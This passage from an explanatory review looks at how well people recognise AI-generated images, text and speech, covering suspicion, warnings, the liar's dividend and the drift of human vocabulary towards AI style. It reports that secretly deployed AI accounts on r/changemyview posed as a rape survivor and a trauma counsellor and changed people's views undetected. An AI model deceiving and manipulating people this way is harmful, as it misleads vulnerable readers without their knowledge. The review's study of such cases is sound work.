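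The false-alarm rate and the hit rate both rose during the year. The odds of mistaking a real item for AI grew by about 16% a month, and the odds of catching an AI item by about 14%, though the second trend falls just short of statistical significance. Over 11 months, these trends would raise the false-alarm rate from roughly 20% to 50% and the hit rate from about 65% to almost 90%. Because d′ would hardly change, the community seems to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling AI from real items. Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined, but the decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

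This happened even though members regularly found out the right answers. However, members also chose what to post, and they may have started challenging each other with real photographs that looked more artificial. That would explain the extra false alarms, but not why members also caught more AI items. The community was also growing quickly, so the later commenters may have been different people. People who join such a group are probably more interested in AI fakes than most.

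To show whether the wider public is becoming warier, surveys would have to ask comparable people the same questions year after year. Auros.ai surveyed 4,000 adults, including 1,000 Australians. Dynamic Business' *Why that 'perfect' product photo might be costing shoppers trust* reports that the Australians question whether an advertisement is real about four times a week on average. A single survey cannot show that uncertainty is growing, though the article presents this result as a sign that it is. Conjointly's repeated surveys cannot settle the question either, because the AI images changed between surveys.

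### Warnings and belief in true information

Warnings are easier to study than everyday exposure because researchers can give them to some people and not others. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment on three methods of countering misinformation. The methods reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, cite other research in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information seem less credible.

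Those studies concern misinformation in general. *Negative consequences of informing voters about deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments on deepfakes. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites that work for the concern that people may come to distrust all content, authentic or not. Training can also increase suspicion without improving accuracy. *Is it AI*, a student thesis by Ederer with 192 participants, found that trained people did better on AI images and worse on real photographs, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

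PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with fabricated videos of politicians. Media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect, but fact-checks of the videos made people less likely to believe them.

A warning can reduce belief in false stories more than in true ones and still cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose it lowers belief in false stories by 10 percentage points and in true stories by 5. If 10 of the 100 stories in a person's feed are false, that person will on average believe one fewer false story but doubt 4.5 more true ones. The warning may still be worth giving if believing a false story does far more harm than doubting a true one.

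### Does familiarity make people less wary?

People who use AI every day might instead grow comfortable with it. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated headshots, some labelled as AI-generated. People who knew little about AI gave the labelled AI pictures lower ratings, while those who knew more rated them more favourably. This result was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

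The study also concerns acceptance more than suspicion, because participants already knew from the label which pictures were AI-generated. Someone who likes AI pictures may be just as quick as anyone else to suspect that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated.

Of the Reddit comments that gave reasons, 53% concluded that the item was AI, compared with 38% of those that drew on specific knowledge of AI tools or their typical faults. Elmas suggests that knowledgeable members may be better at recognising false alarms. But the figures don't show whether the verdicts were right, so these members may just be more trusting.

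In an experiment that PsyPost describes, watching deepfakes repeatedly did not make their claims more believable. The experiment lasted about a week, so it provides little evidence about years of daily contact. Repetition might still lower wariness over that time, since people tend to find a claim more believable after encountering it several times.

Frequent AI users may also check less because they are more often overconfident. Someone who feels sure they can spot a fake has little reason to look up where a picture came from, even if they suspect AI as often as other people do.

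### Accusations in book reviews

Some people bring up the possibility of AI without being asked. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers. The sample covered 78 books in eight categories and dated from February and March 2026. A language model rated how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book. It flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), which Dibia then checked by hand, finding that two did not allege AI authorship.

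Accusations were most common for books about generative AI, where the model flagged 13 of 37 critical reviews (35%). All 13 were reviews of the same three books. Gardening had the next highest share, at 5.7%.

Some of the accusations may well have been right. Several reviewers pointed to pictures that looked AI-generated or to an author who did not seem to exist, and self-published books attracted more suspicion than others. AI text is also common in this market. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) mentions an analysis in which one in five randomly chosen Kindle ebooks contained more than 25% AI-generated text.

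Two reviewers wrongly blamed AI for books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Seven of the 36 real accusations offered no evidence, and four relied mainly on poor writing, such as bad grammar. Russell and colleagues' expert readers instead treated nearly perfect grammar as a sign of AI. Dibia notes that older or cheaper AI models may write less well, but thinks "AI-generated" is becoming a general criticism of formulaic writing. All six accusations in the computer security category were about guides to certification exams, which follow a published list of topics and so tend to seem formulaic whoever writes them.

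A book's subject also seemed to affect how reviewers explained its faults. In reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, reviewers blamed AI 13% of the time for books about AI, 7% for other technical books and 4% for non-technical ones. Reading about AI may bring it to mind as an explanation, much as a warning would. But books about AI may also contain more AI-written text, and Dibia could not separate these two explanations.

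Nobody knows which of these books AI wrote, so the study cannot give a false-alarm rate. It also covers only one period, so it cannot show whether accusations are becoming more common. The accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, but the sample included only bestsellers, so any book that lost most of its sales to suspicion would be missing.

### Does suspicion reduce trust?

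Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, found that people who suspected a photograph was AI-generated were less trusting, even when it was real. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), which was itself written by AI, describes the August 2026 study. The firm showed 77 American adults six versions of a fictional consulting company's home page for ten seconds each. Only the main picture differed. Three versions used images made with ChatGPT, and three used stock photographs of real people.

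Average ratings of trust and professionalism were about the same for real and AI-generated photographs. But participants who suspected a photograph was AI-generated rated the page worse, whether or not they were right. One participant dismissed a real photograph as looking "fake/AI generated".

Suspicion may have lowered these ratings, but people who already disliked a page may also have decided that AI was the reason, as some book reviewers seem to have done. The evidence is also weak, because the firm did not report how many participants suspected AI or test whether the difference could be due to chance, and most participants showed little interest in whether the pictures were AI-generated.

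*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* found a similar link among 765 online participants in the United States, India and Singapore. The more they suspected that a post was AI-generated, the less willing they were to believe or share it. But participants also judged news stories to be AI-generated because the stories seemed untrue, so disbelief can also lead to suspicion.

Suspicion did not always make people unwilling to share a post. The researchers selected two sets of 50 posts that participants had rated about equally likely to be AI-generated. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share averaged 0.65 for one set and 0.05 for the other. The posts that people were more willing to share had more emotional impact, and their text and pictures matched better.

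### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can gain by calling it fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. The denial only has to seem possible, so the liar doesn't need to prove that anyone made a deepfake. In a case Schiff and colleagues describe, a video showed Gabon's president looking healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup.

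To test the idea, Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving a politician, and some then saw a response from that politician. In some responses, the politician called the story fake and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. In others, the politician blamed opponents to rally supporters. The researchers compared these with an apology, a plain denial and no response.

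When people had read about a scandal, the politician won more support by calling it fake than by apologising or staying silent. Calling it fake mostly failed when people had seen a video, though blaming opponents worked in one of the two experiments that used video. Participants' general trust in the media did not fall.

Calling a story fake did not consistently make people believe the scandal less, so doubt about the evidence does not fully explain the gain. Part of it may have come from giving supporters a reason to stay loyal. Schiff and colleagues describe these claims as "at least as effective" as a plain denial, which leaves open how much more effective they are. Only that additional effect depends on people knowing about fakes. In another experiment, the same team found that a fact-check could remove the gain.

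Grohmann and colleagues found a larger effect with video. In early 2024, they recruited 182 people, most of them students, through German-language social media and a survey platform. They showed each person genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or a claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership and how manipulated the video seemed, both from 1 to 7.

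| | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, politician A | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership, politician B | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician A | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician B | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The false deepfake claim clearly worked better than the apology, but an apology confirms that the video is real. The apology may therefore have reduced suspicion, rather than the deepfake claim increasing it. A group that saw no response would have helped to separate these two effects. The researchers also estimated that greater belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point leadership advantage.

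Grohmann and colleagues suggest that Schiff and colleagues' video results were weaker partly because some participants already knew the footage. Few participants in Germany would have recognised two American state politicians, so most had little other information to judge by. As in the American experiments, the deepfake claim did not reduce trust in the media. People who thought the video was fake trusted the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but they may have distrusted it beforehand.

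Audiences can also reject false claims that real recordings are fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, describes an authentic recording that some people claimed was AI-generated. Most commenters did not accept those claims.

Experiments by Schiff and colleagues and by Grohmann and colleagues show that people can benefit from calling genuine evidence fake. Neither team varied how much AI content participants had encountered, so the experiments don't show whether this benefit grows with exposure.

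### When suspicion is worth its cost

Becoming more suspicious can be sensible even if accuracy doesn't improve. If fakes become more common, a person with the same skill should call more things fake. Suspicion can also be worthwhile when fakes are rare, as long as checking is easy and gives a clear answer.

Suppose one in every 1,000 callers who ask a company to change their payment details is a fraudster using a cloned voice, and each successful fraud costs $20,000. If the company never checks, it loses an average of $20 per call. Ringing back on a known number takes a few minutes and barely inconveniences the 999 honest callers, so it makes sense to do it every time.

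Suspicion does more harm when people treat it as proof. A reader has no one to call to find out who wrote a book, and an honest author may be unable to prove authorship. Detection software may not settle the question either. Dibia cites research in which leading detectors flagged 97% of literary prose that AI wrote from a direct prompt, but only 3% of prose from a model further trained on an author's work.

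If only one image in 20 were AI-generated and the Reddit community's error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten of its accusations would be wrong. Its members probably make fewer mistakes with everyday images, because they tend to post difficult ones.

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) argues that teaching people about deepfakes may help them but may also lead them to question legitimate content. The suspicion that protects someone from a false report of a closed polling station could also make them ignore a true one and lose the chance to vote.

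Commenters on r/RealOrAI rarely checked their suspicions in ways that could limit these harms. Only 4% of the comments that gave reasons cited an outside source, such as a reverse image search. The community's ban on revealing answers to challenge posts probably discouraged citing sources. Of the commenters who cited a source, 32% concluded that the item was AI, compared with 53% of all commenters who gave reasons.

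## Do people notice AI when nobody has told them to look?

Members of r/RealOrAI and participants in most experiments know in advance that they will be judging whether something is AI. This gives them an advantage over ordinary readers, who are answering a colleague or looking for a recipe and may give each item only a few seconds. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) lists as a limitation that its participants knew some of the faces were AI-generated.

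People seldom seem to consider that something might be AI unless researchers or something in the situation suggests it. In tests that ask people to spot AI, scores mostly fall between chance and two-thirds correct, so they probably overstate how much AI people notice in daily life.

### What a forewarning adds

The sharpest contrast comes from the small chat experiment in Ramos's review, by Kober, Streit and Wood (2026). Women talked with virtual avatars, with either an AI or a human experimenter as their partner. Those who had been forewarned correctly identified which it was 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not.

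Ramos does not give the size of each group or the wording of the question. If about half of the 21 women were in each group, Ramos's method would give margins of error of roughly 55% to 96% for the forewarned women and 26% to 77% for the others. These ranges overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller than 33 points. The 52% may also reflect women who answered "human" without ever considering AI.

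Forewarning gives people time to test their partner. Jones and Bergen's judges did best when they said something bizarre to see how their partner responded, and few people would try that on someone they assumed was human.

Once people know they are looking for fakes, a further warning may add little. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), participants who read about typical faults in deepfakes before judging videos were no more accurate than those who didn't, though they seemed more confident. But the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes a study by Bozkir and colleagues in which telling people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their judgements.

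### People who hear the question afterwards

The largest experiment with unwarned people had no warned group for comparison. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, 786 people worked in groups of three on tasks such as inventing a film plot, chatting by text for ten minutes. They expected to work with other participants, and nobody told them that some teammates might be AI. They classified each teammate as human, AI or "not sure" only after the chat.

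Participants called 31.7% of the AI teammates AI, and 27.6% of the human ones. This gives a d′ of 0.12, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Because participants suspected human teammates almost as often, the question itself probably prompted much of the suspicion. The hit rate does not mean that about a third of people had noticed an AI during the chat.

The chats contained enough evidence for a statistical model to pick out the AI 95% of the time in groups with two people and one AI, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The AI teammates used a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words such as "the" and "of". Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, although quick replies were not a sign of AI. By the time they heard the question, they could no longer go back and check the chats.

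Participants who knew more about AI did no better. However, each person judged only two teammates, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) also asked a question that didn't mention AI. They showed British adults five clips of the actor Tom Cruise and then asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. Of those who saw only real clips, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who saw four real clips and a skilfully made deepfake.

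The researchers estimated that, among participants who had heard of deepfakes before the experiment, about 41% reported something odd when every clip was real and 48% did when one was fake. Chance could explain that difference. Among participants who had not heard of deepfakes, about 27% reported something odd. Those who had heard of deepfakes were therefore more wary, but not clearly better at detecting them.

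A third group learned in advance that at least one clip was a deepfake. Only 22% picked the fake and nothing else, while 45% picked more than one clip. But among those who picked a single clip, 39% were right, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Evidently, some people could find the fake once they knew to look for one. The study used only one deepfake, of a very famous person, so the percentages may not apply to other deepfakes.

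### Suspicion measured without asking

Even asking people whether anything seemed odd prompts them to search their memories. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) measured suspicion indirectly. They showed 647 American adults an email from "Alex", such as a thank-you note or a job application, and asked them to rate Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers gave four groups different information about who wrote them. The scores below are on a standardised scale where zero is the average.

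| What participants heard | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | +0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | +0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI may have written it | +0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People clearly thought less of Alex when they knew that AI had written the email. But those who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written every word. Any suspicions they had were too weak to affect the ratings.

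Zhu and Molnar also estimated how much suspicion a reminder produces. They assumed that an uncertain reader's rating falls between the "Alex" and "AI" ratings according to how likely AI authorship seems. The implied probability is then the drop from the first rating, divided by the whole distance between the two:

(0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

Even after a reminder, people rated Alex as if there were only a one-in-five chance that AI had written the email. People who got no reminder rated Alex as if the chance were about zero. Meanwhile, 46% of all participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

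Readers may have suspected AI more than these numbers imply, since someone who thinks a false accusation is worse than being fooled might give Alex the benefit of the doubt. The emails were also imaginary, and an employer with a real vacancy might read more critically.

*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment that the same researchers ran seven months later, with 654 new participants and other kinds of message, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. The results were the same. Molnar told Dolan that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more likely to suspect that others did. This is the most direct evidence on whether using AI leads people to suspect it unprompted, and it suggests that use alone does not.

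### When people raise the question themselves

People sometimes wonder whether they have met an AI without a researcher prompting them. In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), 301 of 503 British adults recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a human. The survey could not count the times they met AI and never wondered.

*Are you an AI?* (2026) examines 1,157 crisis counselling conversations in which clients wrongly suspected that their counsellor was an AI. More than two-thirds of these suspicions arose in the first half of the conversation. Common triggers were questions that the counsellor did not answer directly, repetitive or impersonal replies, and long waits. The paper notes that heavy workloads and standard safety scripts could produce the same patterns in human counsellors.

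Young adults made up 61% of the suspicious clients, compared with 53% of clients overall. This could be because more exposure to chatbots makes people quicker to suspect one, but young adults may differ from older clients in many other ways.

In some settings, people recognise AI with no help. Participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) discussed a policy issue with a chatbot. Of the 509 who saw no label identifying it as AI, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The setting may have helped, since a partner in an online study who never tires and has an answer to everything is probably a chatbot. Nobody in the experiment talked to a human, so it is unclear how many would have called a human partner AI too.

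Nearly 30% of those 509 people also reported seeing an AI label, although there was none. People may know they talked to an AI but misremember how they found out.

Studies that ask people when they first noticed an AI can be unreliable, because people who have since learned the truth may remember a vague sense that something was off as a moment of detection. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), for example, people held a video call with an AI without being told it was one. The researchers then told them and asked how long they had taken to realise. Some said less than ten seconds, citing odd facial movements or delays, while others said they never had.

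### Why people miss what they rarely expect

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the displays and 30% when they appeared in only 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

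People miss rare targets for several reasons. When they rarely find anything, they become readier to answer "nothing there", which is a change in criterion. Eye-tracking studies show that they also often fail to look directly at the target, and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and asked them at intervals whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. The task was deliberately monotonous, so boredom may matter less in a varied social media feed.

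Things that are both rare and loosely defined are even harder to notice. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything that belonged to certain broad categories. When only a fifth of the targets came from the broad categories, people missed 37.5% of those and 5% of the specific objects. When the two kinds were equally common, they missed 23% and 9%. "Anything made by AI" is also a broad category, and someone reading the news, unlike the people in the experiment, isn't searching for it.

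If rarity makes people miss things, the spread of AI content might help them notice it. One remedy from visual search supports this idea. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only one of which made people find more of the rare targets. That method inserted short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also raised false alarms.

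People get no such feedback from a feed, so they may not realise how common AI has become. If 30 of every 100 posts are AI-generated and a reader recognises only three of them, AI posts will seem to make up just 3% of the feed.

News reports could correct that impression, but knowing that AI use is common may not be enough to make people suspect it in a particular message. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42% of Americans had used AI to write or edit messages, yet those who heard nothing about AI treated Alex's email as written entirely by a human. Apparently, they didn't think of AI while reading it.

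When people are already looking for AI, its spread probably makes them more likely to call things AI. That would explain why hits and false alarms rose together on r/RealOrAI. When people aren't looking, familiar AI content may stop attracting their attention. Some may still recognise it but see no reason to mention it. Visual search experiments cannot capture this because participants have to report every target they find. Nobody seems to have varied the share of AI posts in a feed and recorded how often people mentioned AI unprompted.

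### AI that went unnoticed in public

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. Members credited them more than 100 times with changing someone's view. The researchers themselves revealed the experiment to the moderators, who told the community in April 2025. The number of people who read the comments is unknown but was certainly far smaller than the membership.

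Over roughly the same period, the Australian radio station CADA broadcast a weekday music show whose presenter, Thy, had an AI-generated voice. The show ran for about six months and reached at least 72,000 listeners, according to audience ratings. In April 2025 the journalist Stephanie Coombes, who had found no surname or biography for Thy, asked publicly who the presenter was. The station's owner then confirmed that Thy was an AI.

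The Velvet Sundown, a rock band with AI-generated music, appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and passed a million monthly listeners in early July. By then, listeners and journalists had noticed that the band's photographs looked artificial and that its four supposed members had left no trace online. Its Spotify profile soon described it as a synthetic music project. As with Thy, much of the evidence that the band was artificial came from looking for the people behind the sound.

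Such cases prove that AI can go unexposed for months in front of a large audience, but they cannot show how often this happens. They leave out AI that nobody has noticed, so one exposed presenter is consistent with one AI presenter on air or 50. They also leave out most AI that people recognised at once, because it rarely makes the news. And they don't show that people have become less observant, since nobody knows how many listeners would have noticed Thy five years earlier.

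The Zurich experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers knew which comments were AI-generated. They reported that no community member had responded to these comments by suggesting they might be AI. However, the community's rules tell members not to accuse one another of using AI, so some readers may have been suspicious and kept quiet.

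## Are people starting to write and speak like AI?

People could also get worse at telling AI from humans even if neither their skill nor the AI models change. If people who read and use AI pick up its typical words and sentence patterns, human writing becomes more like AI writing, and the two get harder to tell apart.

Suppose a reader catches 70% of AI texts and mistakes 30% of human texts for AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.05. If human writing then drifts halfway towards AI writing and the reader keeps the same cut-off, the reader still catches 70% of AI texts but mistakes 50% of human texts for AI, and d′ falls to 0.52. Better generators would also lower d′, but the reader would catch fewer AI texts and mistake the same share of human texts for AI.

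People are starting to write and speak like AI only if they adopt its style in what they write or say without its help. Many studies have found that words typical of AI have become more common since late 2022, but most of them count words in text that AI may have written or edited.

### Research papers and other published text

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) searched the full text of 1,194,287 biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 for 379 words that AI seems to favour, such as "delves" and "potential". For each word, they extended its 2018–2022 trend to estimate how many later papers would have contained it if chatbots had never appeared.

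By that estimate, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained the word "these", but 50% did. The other 67% would have lacked the word, so the smallest share of abstracts that AI could have altered is:

(0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

Counting a single word misses every AI-edited abstract that doesn't use it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers containing at least one of a large set of words, and estimated that 89% of papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI help. This doesn't mean AI wrote 89% of the text. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

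These counts cannot distinguish AI editing from imitation. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that excess words show a departure from the earlier trend but do not prove that AI processed the text. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that some authors may be copying AI's style unaided, but think this effect is smaller and slower than direct editing. Surveys support this view, including one by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing. The gap between sections also suggests editing, because authors who had absorbed the words would probably use them throughout a paper.

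TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* (September 2026) drew a bolder conclusion from the same kind of evidence, an analysis by computational linguist Fırat Mıhcı of 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, AI-associated words rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. In mathematics they went from 0.9 to 1.3, a change too small to distinguish from none.

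The method resembles that of *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), which estimated that AI had processed at least 10% of that year's abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. The published version raised the minimum to 13.5%, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*. Mıhcı's figures fit this work, so there is little reason to doubt the rise itself.

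Mıhcı goes further, describing a cycle in which one AI model rewrites another's draft, a human editor approves it, and it appears under a person's name. Its wording then gradually becomes part of what everyone accepts as human vocabulary. Word counts cannot test this, because they don't show which abstracts went through such a process or whether anyone's idea of human writing has changed. Mıhcı founded the company HumanizeMy.ai, which, judging by its name, has a commercial interest in the subject.

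The same signs have spread beyond research. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 490,000 English-language web pages. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, and words typical of AI writing rose from 11.9 to 26.0. But by July 2026 a detection program found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of such pages, so AI-written text could account for the rise even if people's own writing hasn't changed.

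News writing has changed less. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024, using 7.1 billion words and symbols in total. For each language, it tracked the 20 words that an OpenAI model overused most. Use of these words rose by 15.1% on average, while use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages and less common in the other eight. Here too, journalists may have used AI to write some of the text.

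### Unscripted speech

Speech is better evidence than writing, because people talking without a script cannot paste in a chatbot's sentences. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Use of twenty AI-associated words rose by about 23% overall, compared with 3% for their synonyms. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" fell by a quarter.

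Some of the rise may have other causes. Use of "align" increased by 37%, and guests on technology podcasts had more reason to talk about aligning AI after 2022. The mix of speakers also changed, because longer episodes raised the Lex Fridman podcast's share of the words from about a fifth to nearly a third.

A much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), avoids the second problem. Its data now run to April 2026 and cover 737,083 hours of podcasts. The researchers used a program to screen out scripted episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT appeared. The table shows how far the use of "delve" differed from its comparison.

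| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise in science and technology podcasts was clear, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%, but there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly declined. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common after use of "delve" had declined.

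The same team tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's words. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

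Because the synonym each person encountered was random, the AI must have caused the difference. But the effect lasted minutes in this test, and nobody knows whether it would last for weeks. People also pick up words from each other this way. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people adapt their wording to AI about as much as to another person, while AI adapts to its users far more than people do. In a chat, then, the AI adapting to the human may narrow the gap between them more than the human adapting to the AI.

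Consulting AI seems to change people's writing less than having it write for them. In a randomised trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by heavy AI users clustered together, apart from essays written without AI. Participants who used AI only for advice or to look things up wrote essays closer to the unaided ones.

### Hiding the signs of AI

Once a word becomes known as a sign of AI, some people stop using it. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" dropped sharply in research abstracts soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising. In Mıhcı's data, "delve" appeared in 2.75% of abstracts in 2024 and 0.12% in the incomplete data for 2026.

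Punctuation and sentence length can attract the same suspicion. In a first-hand account published by McGill University, a writer who already wrote like AI when ChatGPT appeared describes later giving up semicolons, dashes and runs of long sentences because of detection software. *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar worry among professional content creators.

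Meanwhile, developers have been removing signs of AI writing from their models. *Beyond Via* (2026) shows that newer models no longer use "delve" and "intricate". In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would start following users' instructions to avoid em dashes (Engadget, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*). ChatGPT still uses them by default, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*. One new lab has trained a model to avoid the sameness of AI prose. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) found the model's writing less predictable but not necessarily better.

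Public discussion of the word "delve" and the arrival of a newer free model came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which explains the word's decline in speech. If people had only stopped hearing it from chatbots, its use should have returned to its old level. It fell below that level, which suggests that some speakers were avoiding it.

The effect on detection depends on who makes the change. Take a reader who calls a text AI whenever it contains a particular sign.

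| What changes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided writers take up the sign | Same | Rises | Falls |
| Unaided writers avoid the sign | Same | Falls | Rises |
| AI users delete it from their drafts | Falls | Same | Falls |
| Developers remove it from the model | Falls | Same | Falls |

When people who write without AI avoid a sign of AI writing, the sign becomes more reliable, at least for a while. If only AI used em dashes, a single dash would be enough to identify AI text. But people who want to pass off AI text as their own hear the same advice and can delete the dashes, and then the sign works only on text from people who didn't take that care. A sign can even come to suggest a human writer. Yakura and colleagues found that later OpenAI models use "delve" less than people do when editing text, so with those models the word is weak evidence of a human. A reader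 who still treated "delve" as a sign of AI would do worse than chance on such text.

Writers also cannot avoid every sign at once, because readers disagree about what the signs are. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman et al., 2026) examined 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged text as AI-generated, and surveyed students in Vermont. The students took neutral, unemotional writing as a sign of AI, while the Wikipedia editors, who expect neutrality, looked for enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Three editors placed about 70% of the flags, so the Wikipedia results may reflect very few people. Still, the findings suggest that both groups were partly judging whether a text suited its setting, and a person can write something unsuitable as easily as a machine can.

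### When a person and an AI both wrote it

Much everyday writing is now a mix of human and AI work, which fits neither of the two answers that detection tests allow, "human" or "AI". A person may draft an email and ask a chatbot to polish it, or give a chatbot a list of points and edit what comes back. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites research in which AI models made writing more formal and removed much of the first person, although they were told to correct only the grammar.

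Detection programs disagree about human writing that AI has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of such abstracts, while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Which program is closer to right depends on whether the question is who had the ideas, who chose the words, or whether AI was involved at all.

Accuracy scores depend on how researchers label texts that a person drafted and an AI polished. Suppose a test has 40 human texts, 40 AI texts and 20 polished texts. A reader gets the first 80 right and calls the other 20 AI. The reader scores 100% if the researchers count polished texts as AI and 80% if they count them as human.

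In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and about half of them were told that detection software would check the result. Then 251 judges saw pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human", not knowing that both writers had used AI. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. On average, both groups had copied the chatbot's text almost word for word, so judges were often choosing between two AI texts. The warning may not have caused this small difference, because all 1,999 comparisons drew on just 41 pieces, and one or two unusual writers could account for the preference.

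Undeclared AI help in a test's "human" texts also distorts its results. If AI secretly wrote half of those texts, the earlier reader with a 70% hit rate and a 30% false-alarm rate would label 70% of the AI-written half and 30% of the genuine half as AI. The measured false-alarm rate would then be 50% and d′ would be 0.52, the same figures that a real drift in human writing produced in the earlier example, even though neither human writing nor the reader has changed.

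Researchers can avoid this by using human texts from before ChatGPT, but these texts cannot show whether people's writing has since become more like AI's. Watching people write without AI would solve both problems. A test that includes mixed texts can offer more than two answers. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of AI models as detectors, uses separate categories for human ideas in AI prose and AI ideas in human prose.

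### Has this made AI harder to recognise?

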